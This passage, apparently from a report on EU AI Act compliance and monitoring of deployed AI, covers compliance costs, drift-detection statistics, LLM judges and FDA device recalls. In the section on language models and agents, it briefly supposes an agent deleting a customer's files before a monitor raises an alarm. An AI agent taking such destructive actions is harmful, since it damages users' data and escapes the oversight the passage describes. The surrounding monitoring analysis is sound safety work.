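| Logging: install a tool that records each step the AI takes | 32 hours | In use; engineers can trace errors that customers report | Identifies the customer's organisation but not the individual user, which the Act requires for some high-risk systems |
| Disclosure: check that users know they are dealing with AI | 2 hours | The existing design was sufficient; the firm wrote down why | None found |
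| Documentation: draw diagrams of the software's structure | 8 hours | Part of the technical file | Most of the file |

Logging took the most time, but the developers wanted it because customers' descriptions of errors were often incomplete. Even so, the firm nearly set it aside for other work. When the installation had problems on the first day, the chief technology officer allowed only one more day, because a longer delay could have made the firm miss a customer's deadline.

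The developers saw "negligible" benefit in the diagrams beyond compliance, and worried about keeping them up to date. In the workshop, they had rated technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management as high effort and low impact, a category labelled "Money Pit". Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that developers engage with duties that help users or themselves, but may treat those that mainly serve auditors as box-ticking.

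The low rating for risk management doesn't apply to safety-critical products. This team made software whose errors users could usually notice and correct, so ordinary debugging may have covered most of its risks. The gas firm wouldn't have learned from debugging that one small frozen pipe could make both its sensor and its mechanical valve fail.

The improvement in attitudes is also weak evidence. Two participants wrote that they now saw an overlap between the rules and product quality, but the surveys asked for their names and a colleague was running the project, so they may have felt pressure to answer favorably. An outside facilitator helped at the workshop, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. After the workshop, seven of the eight participants still agreed that AI governance competes with product quality for time and resources, and this result is more believable because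 it is less flattering to the project.

The guideline by Schrader and colleagues is for agile teams, which develop software in cycles of two or three weeks. Its 12 items add legal duties to their existing routines. For example, a team could add a data-quality check to its "Definition of Done", the list of conditions that work must meet before it counts as finished.

The 11 practitioners gave most items a median of four out of five for clarity, relevance and feasibility. Regular human review of an AI system's output scored five on all three. Documenting how AI had influenced the team's work scored only three for feasibility. Discussing new regulations in the team's regular retrospectives scored three for both relevance and feasibility, and one participant argued that the wider organisation should handle that subject.

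The guideline mixes developing AI with using AI to develop other software, a difference that two participants noticed. Recording that an AI assistant wrote some code may be useful, but the Act's technical documentation describes the AI system that the firm sells. The guideline's 12 items also leave out incident reporting and conformity assessment, so a team could follow them all and still be far from ready to release a high-risk system.

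### A silent trial before release

Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025), in *Navigating the EU AI Act*, use the example of a camera system that looks for defects in the riskiest medical devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves. They compare the AI Act with existing device rules without qualifying a real system. They assume the system is high-risk, which is doubtful because a camera that stays in the factory isn't obviously a component of the pacemaker.

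Their most useful proposal is an extra stage before formal validation. For perhaps two or three months, the model inspects real products, but the staff don't see its results and continue to inspect by eye. The manufacturer then compares the two sets of decisions and proceeds only if the model performs as expected.

Device makers then formally validate the system, often using the calculation behind the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that the system detects at least 99% of defects, the manufacturer must test it on 299 defective samples without a miss. If one device in 1,000 is defective, a factory would have to make about 299,000 devices to find that many real defects. The manufacturer can create artificial defects, but then has to show that they resemble real ones.

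A silent trial can't replace this test. If the factory made 50,000 devices during the trial, about 50 would be defective, and even if the model caught all 50, that would show only that it misses less than about 6% of defects. The model and the human inspectors might also miss some of the same defects, and comparing their decisions wouldn't reveal those.

The gas firm would gain more from a silent trial, because the software would not close any valves. The firm could check whether the pressure rose after each alarm and so count false alarms directly.

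The AI Act would require more monitoring after release than device makers are used to. Under the device rules Zanon Diaz and colleagues describe, a manufacturer generally doesn't have to revalidate this kind of inspection unless it finds a problem. Under the Act, it would have to monitor even a model that stays the same, because lighting, materials or cameras can change.

Storage is another new cost. Device makers may keep validation records for 70 years or more, but they haven't had to keep the raw images used for training. To limit the expense during operation, Zanon Diaz and colleagues suggest storing every image of a defect and a random sample of the rest. But if the model decides which images show defects, a missed defect would count as normal, and a manufacturer that kept 1% of normal images would have only a 1% chance of still having the one an investigator needed. It would be safer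 to keep all images for as long as problems usually take to appear, then delete some.

### Evidence that only the supplier has

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) considers a hiring system built on another company's language model. The model extracts information from CVs, compares it with the job description and scores the applicants. A recruiter makes the final decision. Several of the researchers work for the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, whose developers and compliance staff helped turn the Act's technical requirements into a checklist.

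The checklist has 94 items and 488 questions. Examples include which features of a CV the firm assumes will predict job performance, and whether a supplier's update could change the scores. If each question took half an hour, to pick an illustrative figure, one person would need about six weeks to answer them all. Punzi and colleagues have not yet tested the checklist with users, so the real time is unknown.

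Some answers depend on information from the supplier. If the authorities ask, a developer of a general-purpose model must describe its training methods and main design choices to them in detail, but the firms that build on its model are entitled to only a shorter description. The AI Office's voluntary contract terms could help fill this gap, but the office had not published them when Punzi and colleagues wrote.

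Buyers can replace some of the missing information with their own tests. The hiring firm could remove one attribute at a time from a CV, or swap only the applicant's name, and see whether the score changes. But it can't tell from these tests whether the model was trained on similar cases, which would inflate the results. The contract therefore needs to cover what the firm can't test, as well as advance notice of updates and the right to stay on a tested version long enough to check the next one.

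Many firms seem to accept much less. Ten of the 15 people interviewed by McCormack and colleagues said they had to rely on blind faith that outside suppliers complied with the rules. Two said auditors faced financial pressure to approve compliance, so a supplier's certificate may not be enough either.

### What compliance costs

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a cost of €23,850 to €40,400 per system, an estimate it attributes to the European Commission without giving a breakdown. Mills says the estimate covers only the additional cost for systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules, and that other systems will cost more.

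DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a trade association for technology companies, cites much higher figures for a small or medium-sized firm and attributes the lower of these to the Commission too.

| Estimate | What it covers | Initial cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, according to Mills | Extra cost per system where product-safety and quality rules already apply | €23,850–€40,400 | Not given |
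| Commission, according to DIGITALEUROPE | A smaller firm developing a high-risk system | Up to €319,000 | Up to €150,000 |
| Other studies, according to DIGITALEUROPE | The same, with certification and staff | €600,000 | Not given |

The quality management system probably explains much of the difference. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) describes an earlier version of this dispute. Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, included the cost of setting up such a system, which runs to hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff left it out because they believed most companies making AI systems already had one, and said that including it was "misleading".

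Each approach suits a different kind of firm. A medical device maker already has a quality system and needs to extend it. A young software company with code review and a release checklist may have to build most of one, so the low estimate would be far too low for it.

*€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, gives almost the same range as DIGITALEUROPE for a firm with 50 workers, €320,000 to €600,000, and warns that this could take up to 40% of profits. The similarity suggests that both used the same studies, so the article adds little independent support. If €600,000 is 40% of a firm's profits, the firm makes a profit of €1.5 million a year, and the later cost of €150,000 would take 10% of it. That is still a heavy burden, but a firm that sells its system for several years can spread the initial cost.

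These estimates are forecasts, and the effort reported so far is much smaller. At an illustrative €75 an hour, the start-up's three actions cost about €3,150, but they were only first steps on three of 14 requirements. At the same rate, ten hours of compliance work a month costs €9,000 a year, or 6% of the €150,000 forecast. It seems more likely that most firms have barely started than that the forecasts are too high.

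### The dispute over the burden

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the July 2026 amendments mostly provided more time. The economic argument comes from the Draghi report on European competitiveness. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's (2026) summary of that argument, accumulating rules raise compliance costs and make it harder for new firms to enter a market.

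Smaller firms complain that complying with regulation takes too much money and time. KIBV (2026), a German association of AI companies, quotes one that spent heavily on staff and consultants without adding any real value to its product. Another, which makes legal software, faced about a thousand pages of regulatory material, more than it could study. KIBV calls these cases representative but was lobbying for lighter rules at the time.

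Some of the burden comes from the way the EU introduced the rules. The European Commission warned that missing standards and delays in setting up authorities could significantly raise the cost of compliance. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports that businesses often wanted clearer guidance more than different rules. The white paper *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), which draws on interviews with companies, finds that firms struggled less with the AI Act itself than with overlaps between it and other EU laws, such as those on medical devices, machinery and financial services.

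The consumer-protection objection is that lighter duties would shift risks onto people who can't see or avoid them. A job applicant can't inspect the software that rejected their CV, and a household can't choose who controls the valves in its street. A firm's size is also a poor guide to the harm it could do. If a small company's software protected 100,000 homes, an initial cost of €319,000 would come to just over €3 per home.

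Interviews with people inside firms partly support this argument. Thirteen of the 15 people McCormack and colleagues interviewed described a rush to adopt AI without properly considering the risks, and five worried that fines were too low or ineffective. Most of Wang and Groth's interviewees said audits, legal duties and fear of fines drove their work on data quality. This suggests that voluntary rules would achieve less, though it doesn't show that every duty in the Act is worth its cost.

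The critics' most convincing objections are to overlapping rules and delayed guidance. Two laws that require separate files on the same hazard add work without adding protection, and a firm can't plan around guidance that hasn't been published. These are good reasons to merge the files and publish standards sooner, but they don't justify dropping the tests or the monitoring.

### Relief for smaller firms

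The 2026 amendments partly follow this approach. The original Act allowed only microenterprises to use a simplified quality management system. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* explains that the Commission proposed extending this to all small and medium-sized firms, and the amended Act lets smaller firms run simpler systems. The Commission also wanted some relief for "small mid-caps", companies just too large to count as small or medium-sized.

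Another change could help firms of any size that make regulated products. The new Article 2(13), reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lets the Commission limit specific AI Act duties where a product law in Section A of Annex I already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027, a year before the duties for these products begin. A maker of medical devices may then be able to drop some duplicate work, but the gas firm does not benefit because its product falls under Annex III.

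The Act promised small firms a simplified form for technical documentation, but a late form can delay that documentation. The form was still missing 20 months after the law's enactment, when Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos wrote up their trial, and the start-up didn't know whether to write the full documentation or wait. Waiting for the layout is reasonable, but any version of the form will probably require a description of the system's purpose, training data and test results. A small firm can record this information while its developers still remember it.

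## Experiments on monitoring methods

A model can become less accurate after release even if nobody changes it, and complaints or adverse-event databases may reveal this late or not at all. To test monitoring methods, researchers introduce a known fault into a stream of data, then measure how long each method takes to raise an alarm and how many false alarms it raises. More sensitive methods usually detect the fault sooner but raise more false alarms.

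### The monitoring loop

Suppose a hospital uses software that flags chest X-rays showing possible lung cancer. Continuous monitoring would go through these steps:

1. Log each X-ray, the software's output, the model version and the alarm threshold.
2. Find out the right answer, known as the label, for example from a biopsy or a later scan.
3. Calculate measures such as sensitivity (the share of cancers flagged), both overall and for subgroups such as older patients or those X-rayed on one scanner.
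4. Compare the results with a baseline, usually performance at release.
5. Raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a limit set in advance.
6. Investigate the cause.
7. Correct the fault, return to an earlier version (a rollback) or withdraw the software.

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for a warning and for stopping, and treats retraining as an option only after an investigation. This order makes sense because retraining on images from a faulty scanner could build the fault into the model. *State of the AI*, an account of monitoring radiology software developed in-house, describes daily checks for technical failures and weekly checks for drift.

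Labels are usually the hardest part, and the main methods differ in how far they depend on them.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for changed inputs | A new scanner or a different mix of patients | Whether the change affects accuracy; changes in the right answer for the same input |
| Accuracy estimates without labels | Unfamiliar cases on which the model is probably unreliable | Confident errors; changes in the right answer for the same input |
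| Sequential tests on labelled outcomes | An actual fall in performance | Recent falls, and falls in groups with few cases |
| Human review of samples | Kinds of error that nobody had planned to measure | Rare errors, and errors that reviewers also make |
| Automated review of language-model outputs | Common faults in large volumes of text | Errors that the reviewing model can't recognise from the information it receives |

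### How many cases it takes

If the software found 90% of cancers at release, how many confirmed cancers does the hospital need before it can notice a fall to 85%? With p₀ as the old sensitivity and p₁ as the new one, the usual approximation is:

n = [(z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Setting z₁ to 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives the test 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The hospital then needs [(1.645 × 0.300 + 0.84 × 0.357) / 0.05]², or about 250 confirmed cancers.

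If 2% of X-rays show cancer, a hospital that takes 100 a day would need about 12,600 X-rays, or four months, to detect a five-point fall in the share of cancers found. Detecting a fall to 80% would take only about 70 cancers, or five weeks. But detecting the five-point fall in a group that makes up a tenth of patients would take 126,000 X-rays, or almost three and a half years. For small groups, a firm has to pool data from many hospitals or accept that it will notice only large falls.

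The 250 cases must include cancers that the software missed. If only flagged patients get a biopsy, every confirmed cancer will be one that the software found, and the software's measured sensitivity will be 100%. For software that clears X-rays without a radiologist, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the cleared images. This would work, but slowly, because at 90% sensitivity, 1,000 cleared X-rays would contain only about two missed cancers.

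### Late labels

A missed cancer may take months to discover. If labels arrive six months late, the hospital in this example would notice the fall after about ten months instead of four.

In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) measured the effect of delay on a model that uses survey answers to predict whether technology workers will seek mental health treatment. They gradually weakened the link between treatment and one answer, about how much a person's condition interferes with work. The model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right, fell from 78% to below 70%.

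In a simulation with 300 people a day, a monitor set to detect a five-point fall in precision first raised an alarm after about 10 days when labels were immediate and about 17 days when they were a week late. When labels were a month late, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended on day 33. Even with immediate labels, precision seemed to recover for the three readings after the first alarm, so a team that dismissed that alarm as a blip would have waited another week for the second.

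### Looking at the data repeatedly

The 5% limit on false alarms holds for a single planned test. A hospital that ran a separate test every month would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²).

Checking more often with an ordinary statistical test produces more false alarms. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated the monitoring of a language-model product and repeated such a test after every new observation. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing changed. In the runs with a real change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change.

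Sequential tests solve this by keeping a running score that stays valid however often people check it. For the X-ray software, the score could start at 1. Each missed cancer multiplies it by 1.5, because a miss is 1.5 times as likely at 85% sensitivity as at 90% (15% against 10%). Each detected cancer multiplies it by 0.944, which is 85% divided by 90%. While sensitivity stays at 90%, the average score doesn't grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. If sensitivity drops to 85% on the first day, the score reaches 20 after an average of roughly 250 cancers.

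A long period of good performance makes this score slower to respond. After 250 cancers with no change in performance, the score would typically have dropped to about 0.07, and a later decline in performance would take almost twice as long to detect. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this by never letting the score drop below its starting value. But this makes a false alarm certain eventually, so engineers choose a threshold that makes false alarms acceptably rare.

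An alarm threshold that suits one site may not suit another. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) used CUSUM charts to look for growing gaps in error rates between patient groups in simulated data for 16 diseases. At the main threshold, the charts raised 27 false alarms and missed eight real shifts. These failures depended far more on which random set of patients the computer had generated than on the disease. A vendor that sets one threshold for all its hospitals should therefore expect too many alarms at some and too few at others.

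*What Changed?* (2026) compares several detectors after adjusting each one, where possible, to give no false alarms on unchanging data. DDM and EDDM, two common detectors that track a model's error rate, raised false alarms at every setting tried. Page–Hinkley avoided them only at a threshold that missed every change in one set of test data, and ADWIN missed 60% of those changes. A sequential test had no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect changes. That delay seems reasonable for an alarm that staff can trust, though the ranking may not hold elsewhere because the data were simple simulated streams with ten runs of each.

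### Tests for changed inputs

Input tests compare new data with a reference set, often one input at a time. They need no labels, so they can run from the first day.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated a month of daily checks on census data about income. Each day's batch came from the same data set as the reference, so every alarm was false. The table compares two popular methods. The Population Stability Index sorts values into bins and compares the share in each. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two distributions.

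| Records per day | Days with a false alarm, out of 30: Population Stability Index | Days with a false alarm, out of 30: Kolmogorov–Smirnov test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 |

The index did badly on small batches because of random variation. With ten bins and 50 records, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18, just below the usual alarm level of 0.2. Singh checked many inputs every day, so some were likely to exceed that level by chance. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also detected real changes best, raising an alarm on up to 90% of the days after Singh shifted people's ages. A third method, maximum mean discrepancy, gave few false alarms at its default settings but detected almost none of the shifts.

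Singh also reports that a stricter threshold, which corrects for testing 14 inputs at once, greatly reduced false alarms. But the published counts are identical with and without the correction. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level would give a false alarm on about half of all days, so the software probably applied a correction in both cases.

A change in inputs can be real without making the software less accurate. If the hospital starts to X-ray more young adults, the test will detect a change in age, but the software may perform as well as before or better, because young lungs have fewer old scars that resemble cancer. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of monitoring techniques, also notes that the shifts these methods detect may not affect performance.

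Missing a real drop in performance is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. In the mental health simulation by Lafrance and colleagues, the distribution of people's answers stayed the same, but what those answers meant for treatment changed. Input tests raised only scattered alarms, which did not track the loss of precision. The same could happen in practice if a new treatment guideline changed which patients need surgery while the patients themselves stayed the same.

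For these reasons, an input alarm should start an investigation, not automatic retraining. One laboratory that uses a neural network to look for remaining leukaemia cells set its rule to declare drift only if at least five samples on the same day deviated in the same direction. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* reports 26 alerts among the laboratory's 874 samples (3%) over six months. Most of the alerts came from individual unusual cases, and no day met the rule for drift.

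### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods try to tell harmful changes from harmless ones without waiting for labels. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) introduces D3M, which relies on disagreement between models. If several models fit the original data equally well but give different answers on new cases, at least one of them must be wrong, possibly the released model. D3M tends not to raise alarms over harmless changes, with statistical guarantees under certain assumptions, but its detection rate varied noticeably between runs.

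Monitoring methods that rely only on logged inputs and outputs cannot detect when only the correct answers change, because the same model given the same inputs will produce the same outputs.

Doctors' agreement with the software is a tempting substitute for labels. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, simulated the monitoring of two commercial chest X-ray products at two large British hospital organisations. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform. The team looked for unusual images, used CUSUM charts to track how often each product reported a finding, and asked four readers at each site to accept or reject the software's results in ten sessions over three months.

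Reporting rates stayed mostly stable. Agreement was steady at one site and rose at the other. Luis and colleagues interpret the rise as a possible sign of automation bias, but it could also mean that readers had learned where the software was reliable. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations without labels, so a monitoring method that counts rising agreement as an improvement could miss a growing safety problem.

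### When treatment prevents the predicted outcome

Labels can also make software look less accurate than it is if people act on its predictions, and the error grows as treatment prevents more cases. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, if nobody intervened. Software flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100, so its true sensitivity is 80%. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 40 cases. The records then show 60 cases of sepsis, 40 of them flagged, which gives an apparent sensitivity of 67%. The share of alerts that seem correct falls from 40% to 20%.

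*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) found in simulations that this bias can be large. When the software raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value, and the measured share of alerts that were correct was off by about 65%. A hospital that trusted these measurements might withdraw software that was saving lives.

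The proposed remedy is to estimate how many cases treatment prevented and add them back. In the example, adding back 40 cases restores both original figures. The correction worked well in the simulations, but it requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect. That estimate depends on having recorded every important difference between treated and untreated patients, an assumption nobody can fully test.

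Hiding the software's output for a random group of patients would give cleaner evidence. Ansari and colleagues object that this could put those patients at risk once doctors rely on the software. The objection is strong for sepsis software but weaker for software that, for example, predicts missed appointments.

### AEGIS

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework of the same name for medical AI that its maker retrains on new data. One module manages the data, another measures performance and drift, and a third applies rules for deciding what to do about a detected problem. The maker tests every version on the same fixed "golden" data set, which it never uses for training. It also tests the current model on each new batch of data before adding that batch to the training set.

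Each time, the framework assesses the new version and the version already in use separately. It approves the new version, approves it with extra monitoring, sends it to clinicians for review, or rejects it. It also raises an alarm if the version in use appears to be at risk. A rejection and an alarm can therefore occur together, leaving the maker with a failing product and no acceptable replacement. Planning for this case is useful because an ordinary release checklist covers only the new version.

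Afdideh and colleagues first tried AEGIS on a sepsis model with public intensive-care data. After five uneventful rounds of retraining, they designed situations to produce each decision.

| Situation | Decision on the new version | Alarm for the version in use |
|---|---|---|
| Data from a second hospital | Approve with extra monitoring | No |
| Clean new data, but training data mixed with another hospital's | Clinical review | No |
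| 100 patients with extremely distorted measurements | Approve | Yes |
| Clean data | Approve | No |
| 25,000 records with corrupted measurements and labels | Reject | Yes |

These results show that the decision rules work as written. They provide little evidence of how well AEGIS would detect an unplanned problem, as Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge.

A better test used real differences between two hospitals. It used 100 batches of patients from each to check whether the drift score, which compares 34 inputs, crossed the lower of its two alarm thresholds. The score never crossed the threshold with 100 patients per batch. It crossed for 11% of the second hospital's batches with 200 patients and for all of them with 500. The first hospital's batches caused no false alarms, but by the rule of three, even 100 independent batches could not rule out a false alarm rate of 3%.

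The threshold of 0.30 may be too high. With 100 patients, the average score was 0.001 for the first hospital and 0.153 for the second, so a lower threshold would probably have detected the difference with far fewer patients.

The second trial, of software that outlines brain tumours on scans, shows how much depends on such choices. AEGIS rejected the last five versions because their outlines overlapped less with experts' outlines than those of the best released version had. A tolerance of just over 1.9 percentage points would have let all five through. The alarm, by contrast, had no tolerance, and it went off once because the overlap on new data fell from 74.8% to 74.5%. If underlying performance is stable, such a rule will raise an alarm about half the time by chance.

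Afdideh and colleagues call all their thresholds illustrative and tell manufacturers to derive their own from a risk analysis. AEGIS therefore gives a firm a good structure for its decisions, but the firm still has to set the most difficult numbers itself. Its drift score covers only inputs, so a firm could detect a change in the link between symptoms and sepsis only from labelled results.

### Language models and agents

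A chatbot's answer rarely has a single correct label, and people can read only a fraction of the answers. Many firms therefore use a second language model, called a judge, to score them.

Judges make many mistakes. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical support assistant at a government agency whose developers had people check 21 of the judge's verdicts. About 76% were sound, but with so few verdicts, the true figure could be from about 53% to 92%. The developers decided to act on average scores, and to change the assistant's source material because of a single verdict only if a person confirmed it. A judge also needs the right information. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge that received only the answer reported no error in three runs.

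Errors by the judge make a real decline in answer quality harder to notice. Suppose the judge catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If the true failure rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the reported failure rate rises only from 13.5% to 17%.

A firm can correct an AI judge's rejection rate by having people rate a random sample of the answers. If the judge rejects 13.5% of 10,000 answers, and its rejection rate on the sample is 8.5 points higher than the human one, the best estimate is that people would reject 5% of all the answers. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines this correction with a sequential test that limits false alarms. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows how to calculate the number of human ratings needed, and recommends collecting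 more for the kinds of answer on which the judge is least reliable.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix used human raters to monitor a language model that judges short messages explaining why the service recommends a film or series. The system produced hundreds of thousands of messages a week, and Netflix dropped any that still failed after three revisions. Each week, at least three people rated every message in a sample of about 300. The system would raise an alert if the judge's rate of agreement with the majority fell more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. Another language model would then rewrite the judge's instructions, and staff would review the new version before release, keeping the old one in case they needed to roll back.

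No alert occurred during the five-week test, so the test doesn't show whether the alert works. The alert also becomes more lenient when raters disagree with one another, which could hide a decline on the hardest messages. During the test, raters kept finding faults that the agreement scores did not reveal, such as comparisons between stand-up comedians from very different cultures, and messages that met every rule but were confusing. This is good evidence for continuing human review even when the measurements look fine.

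The judge may change if its supplier updates it. To detect this, Li keeps 200 answers with fixed human scores and has the judge rescore one of them after every five new items. Since these answers stay the same, a shift in the judge's scores for them means the judge has changed. In Li's simulations, the judge changed after 300 of 1,200 items.

| Change | Runs in which the monitor detected it | Typical delay |
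|---|---|---|
| New version of the judge, scoring assistant answers | 60 of 60 | 498 items |
| New version of the judge, scoring summaries | 50 of 60 | 555 items |
| No change | 2 of 60 (false alarms) | – |

The same system detected a real decline in the product in 41 of 60 runs for assistant answers and 56 of 60 for summaries. The decline affected only one topic. In a separate comparison, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild version of it. The method cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item.

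Agents carry out a series of actions, so they also need a monitor that raises the alarm before harm occurs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) therefore measures delay as the share of steps a model completes before a correct alarm. In a 20-step task, a delay of 40% means the alarm comes after step eight, which is too late if the agent deleted a customer's files at step five. Firms need to require approval before actions like that, however good their monitors are.

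### What simulated drift leaves out

Researchers can measure how late an alarm was in a simulation because they know exactly when the change began. They cannot do this precisely in a real hospital, where staff may replace a scanner, adopt a new guideline and see more winter infections in the same month, making it unclear exactly when performance started to fall.

Simulated data also vary unusually little before the planted change. Singh drew every batch from one data set, without weekends, holidays or seasons, so false alarms are probably more common in practice. *Two-phase drift monitoring and automatic retraining (TPDM-AR) for electric load forecasting* provides weak evidence of this. It adds drift to electricity demand data, and the drift grows through March to between 10% and 50%. The Page–Hinkley detector raised its first alarm earlier for the largest drift (11 March) than for the smallest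 (25 March), as it should. Another detector, KSWIN, raised its first alarm on 15 March whatever the size of the drift, which suggests that it was reacting to something already in the data.

A simulation also cannot show how often models deteriorate. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found deterioration in 91% of 128 combinations of models and data sets, but warns that this figure is not an estimate of how many pathology products will deteriorate.

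It is also easy to leave out practical failures. In the chest X-ray study by Luis and colleagues, the platform kept its raw monitoring data for only 30 days. The researchers extracted one site's data too late, so they could report two of their three kinds of monitoring only for the other site. A firm could look for such weaknesses by planting a fault in logged data, replaying the data through its monitoring system without warning the staff on duty, and measuring the time until someone decides whether to switch the model off.

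## Records of AI products in use

Researchers studying faults in products already on sale have to rely on records from makers, users and regulators. The longest such record for AI covers medical devices in the United States, where the FDA reviews products before release and collects reports of problems afterwards. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 78% of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA has cleared are for radiology.

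Nearly all of these devices went through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The procedure does not require a prospective test on patients (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*). The American record therefore shows what happens when a regulator combines a fairly light review with mandatory reporting, but it gives little evidence of how a stricter review would perform.

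### Reports of malfunctions and injuries

Device makers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that a product may have contributed to, and about malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Importers and hospitals have reporting duties too. The agency publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, and 91% of the reports described malfunctions.

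| Product category | Malfunctions | Injuries | Deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System that identifies bacteria in patients' samples | 316 | 3 | 0 | 319 |
| Home blood-glucose monitor | 231 | 42 | 2 | 275 |
| Analysis of blood flow to the heart | 94 | 7 | 0 | 101 |
| All others | 216 | 32 | 0 | 248 |
| Total | 857 | 84 | 2 | 943 |

According to Babic and colleagues, fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their breakdown doesn't quite support the 98% figure, since the four largest product categories add up to 776 reports, or 82%. The reports are still very concentrated, and the database contains almost nothing on most AI devices.

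The categories are also a poor guide to what happened. Neither of the two deaths appears to have been related to the glucose monitor, and one of its "malfunctions" was a user's expired test strip. A hospital monitoring platform had only two reports, but in both an emergency alert had failed to reach the right staff, which could kill someone if it happened again.

All 943 reports omit the location of the event, 32% omit the date and 30% omit the reporter's occupation. Location is also missing from 90% of reports on other devices, but it matters more for AI because a model may work well in one hospital and badly in another. Without locations, nobody could tell from the database if ten reports came from hospitals with the same scanner.

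*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis in which researchers read 266 reports on machine-learning devices one by one. Of these reports, 16% described actual harm and 4% described near misses. In more than half of the harmful events, a patient received extra X-rays, usually because a scan had stopped or come out badly and staff had to repeat it.

The main problem was the data going into the algorithm in 82% of the 266 events, and an error by the algorithm itself in about 9%. Mistakes in using the device made up 7% of events but were about four times as likely to involve harm. A single mammography product accounted for more than two thirds of the reports, so these shares may not apply to other devices. Even so, a maker that monitored only its model's accuracy would have missed most of these events.

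### Errors that no single report can show

Suppose a device estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. That isn't necessarily an error, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it estimates 80% for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong. As Babic and colleagues explain with this example, the fault is visible only in the whole group, whereas MAUDE collects reports about individual events.

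Gradual degradation is hard to report for the same reason. If X-ray software that used to find 90% of lung cancers now finds 85%, it misses 15 in every 100 instead of 10. Each of the five extra misses looks just like the ten that doctors already expected, so no doctor sees a malfunction and the maker may never receive a complaint. Staff who find the software unhelpful may also stop looking at it without filing a report.

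Researchers find such declines in performance when they track a model's results over time. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite work by Kolla and colleagues showing that false positives from a risk model used across the US veterans' health service increased over the years.

Babic and colleagues suggest that makers send the FDA a quarterly update if they have significantly changed the training data or if the conditions of use have changed substantially. They accept that a maker may not know that conditions have changed. Regular figures on measured performance, with the number of cases they are based on, would be more useful because they could reveal a decline even if nobody had noticed its cause. Post-market monitoring under the EU AI Act should produce such figures, but the provider keeps them unless an authority asks for them.

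### Recalls and clinical evidence

Recalls are firmer evidence than reports, because the company has accepted that something needs fixing. In the United States, a recall can be a correction, such as new software, or a removal from the market.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), after a median of 458 days.

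| Devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Without one | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information about studies missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

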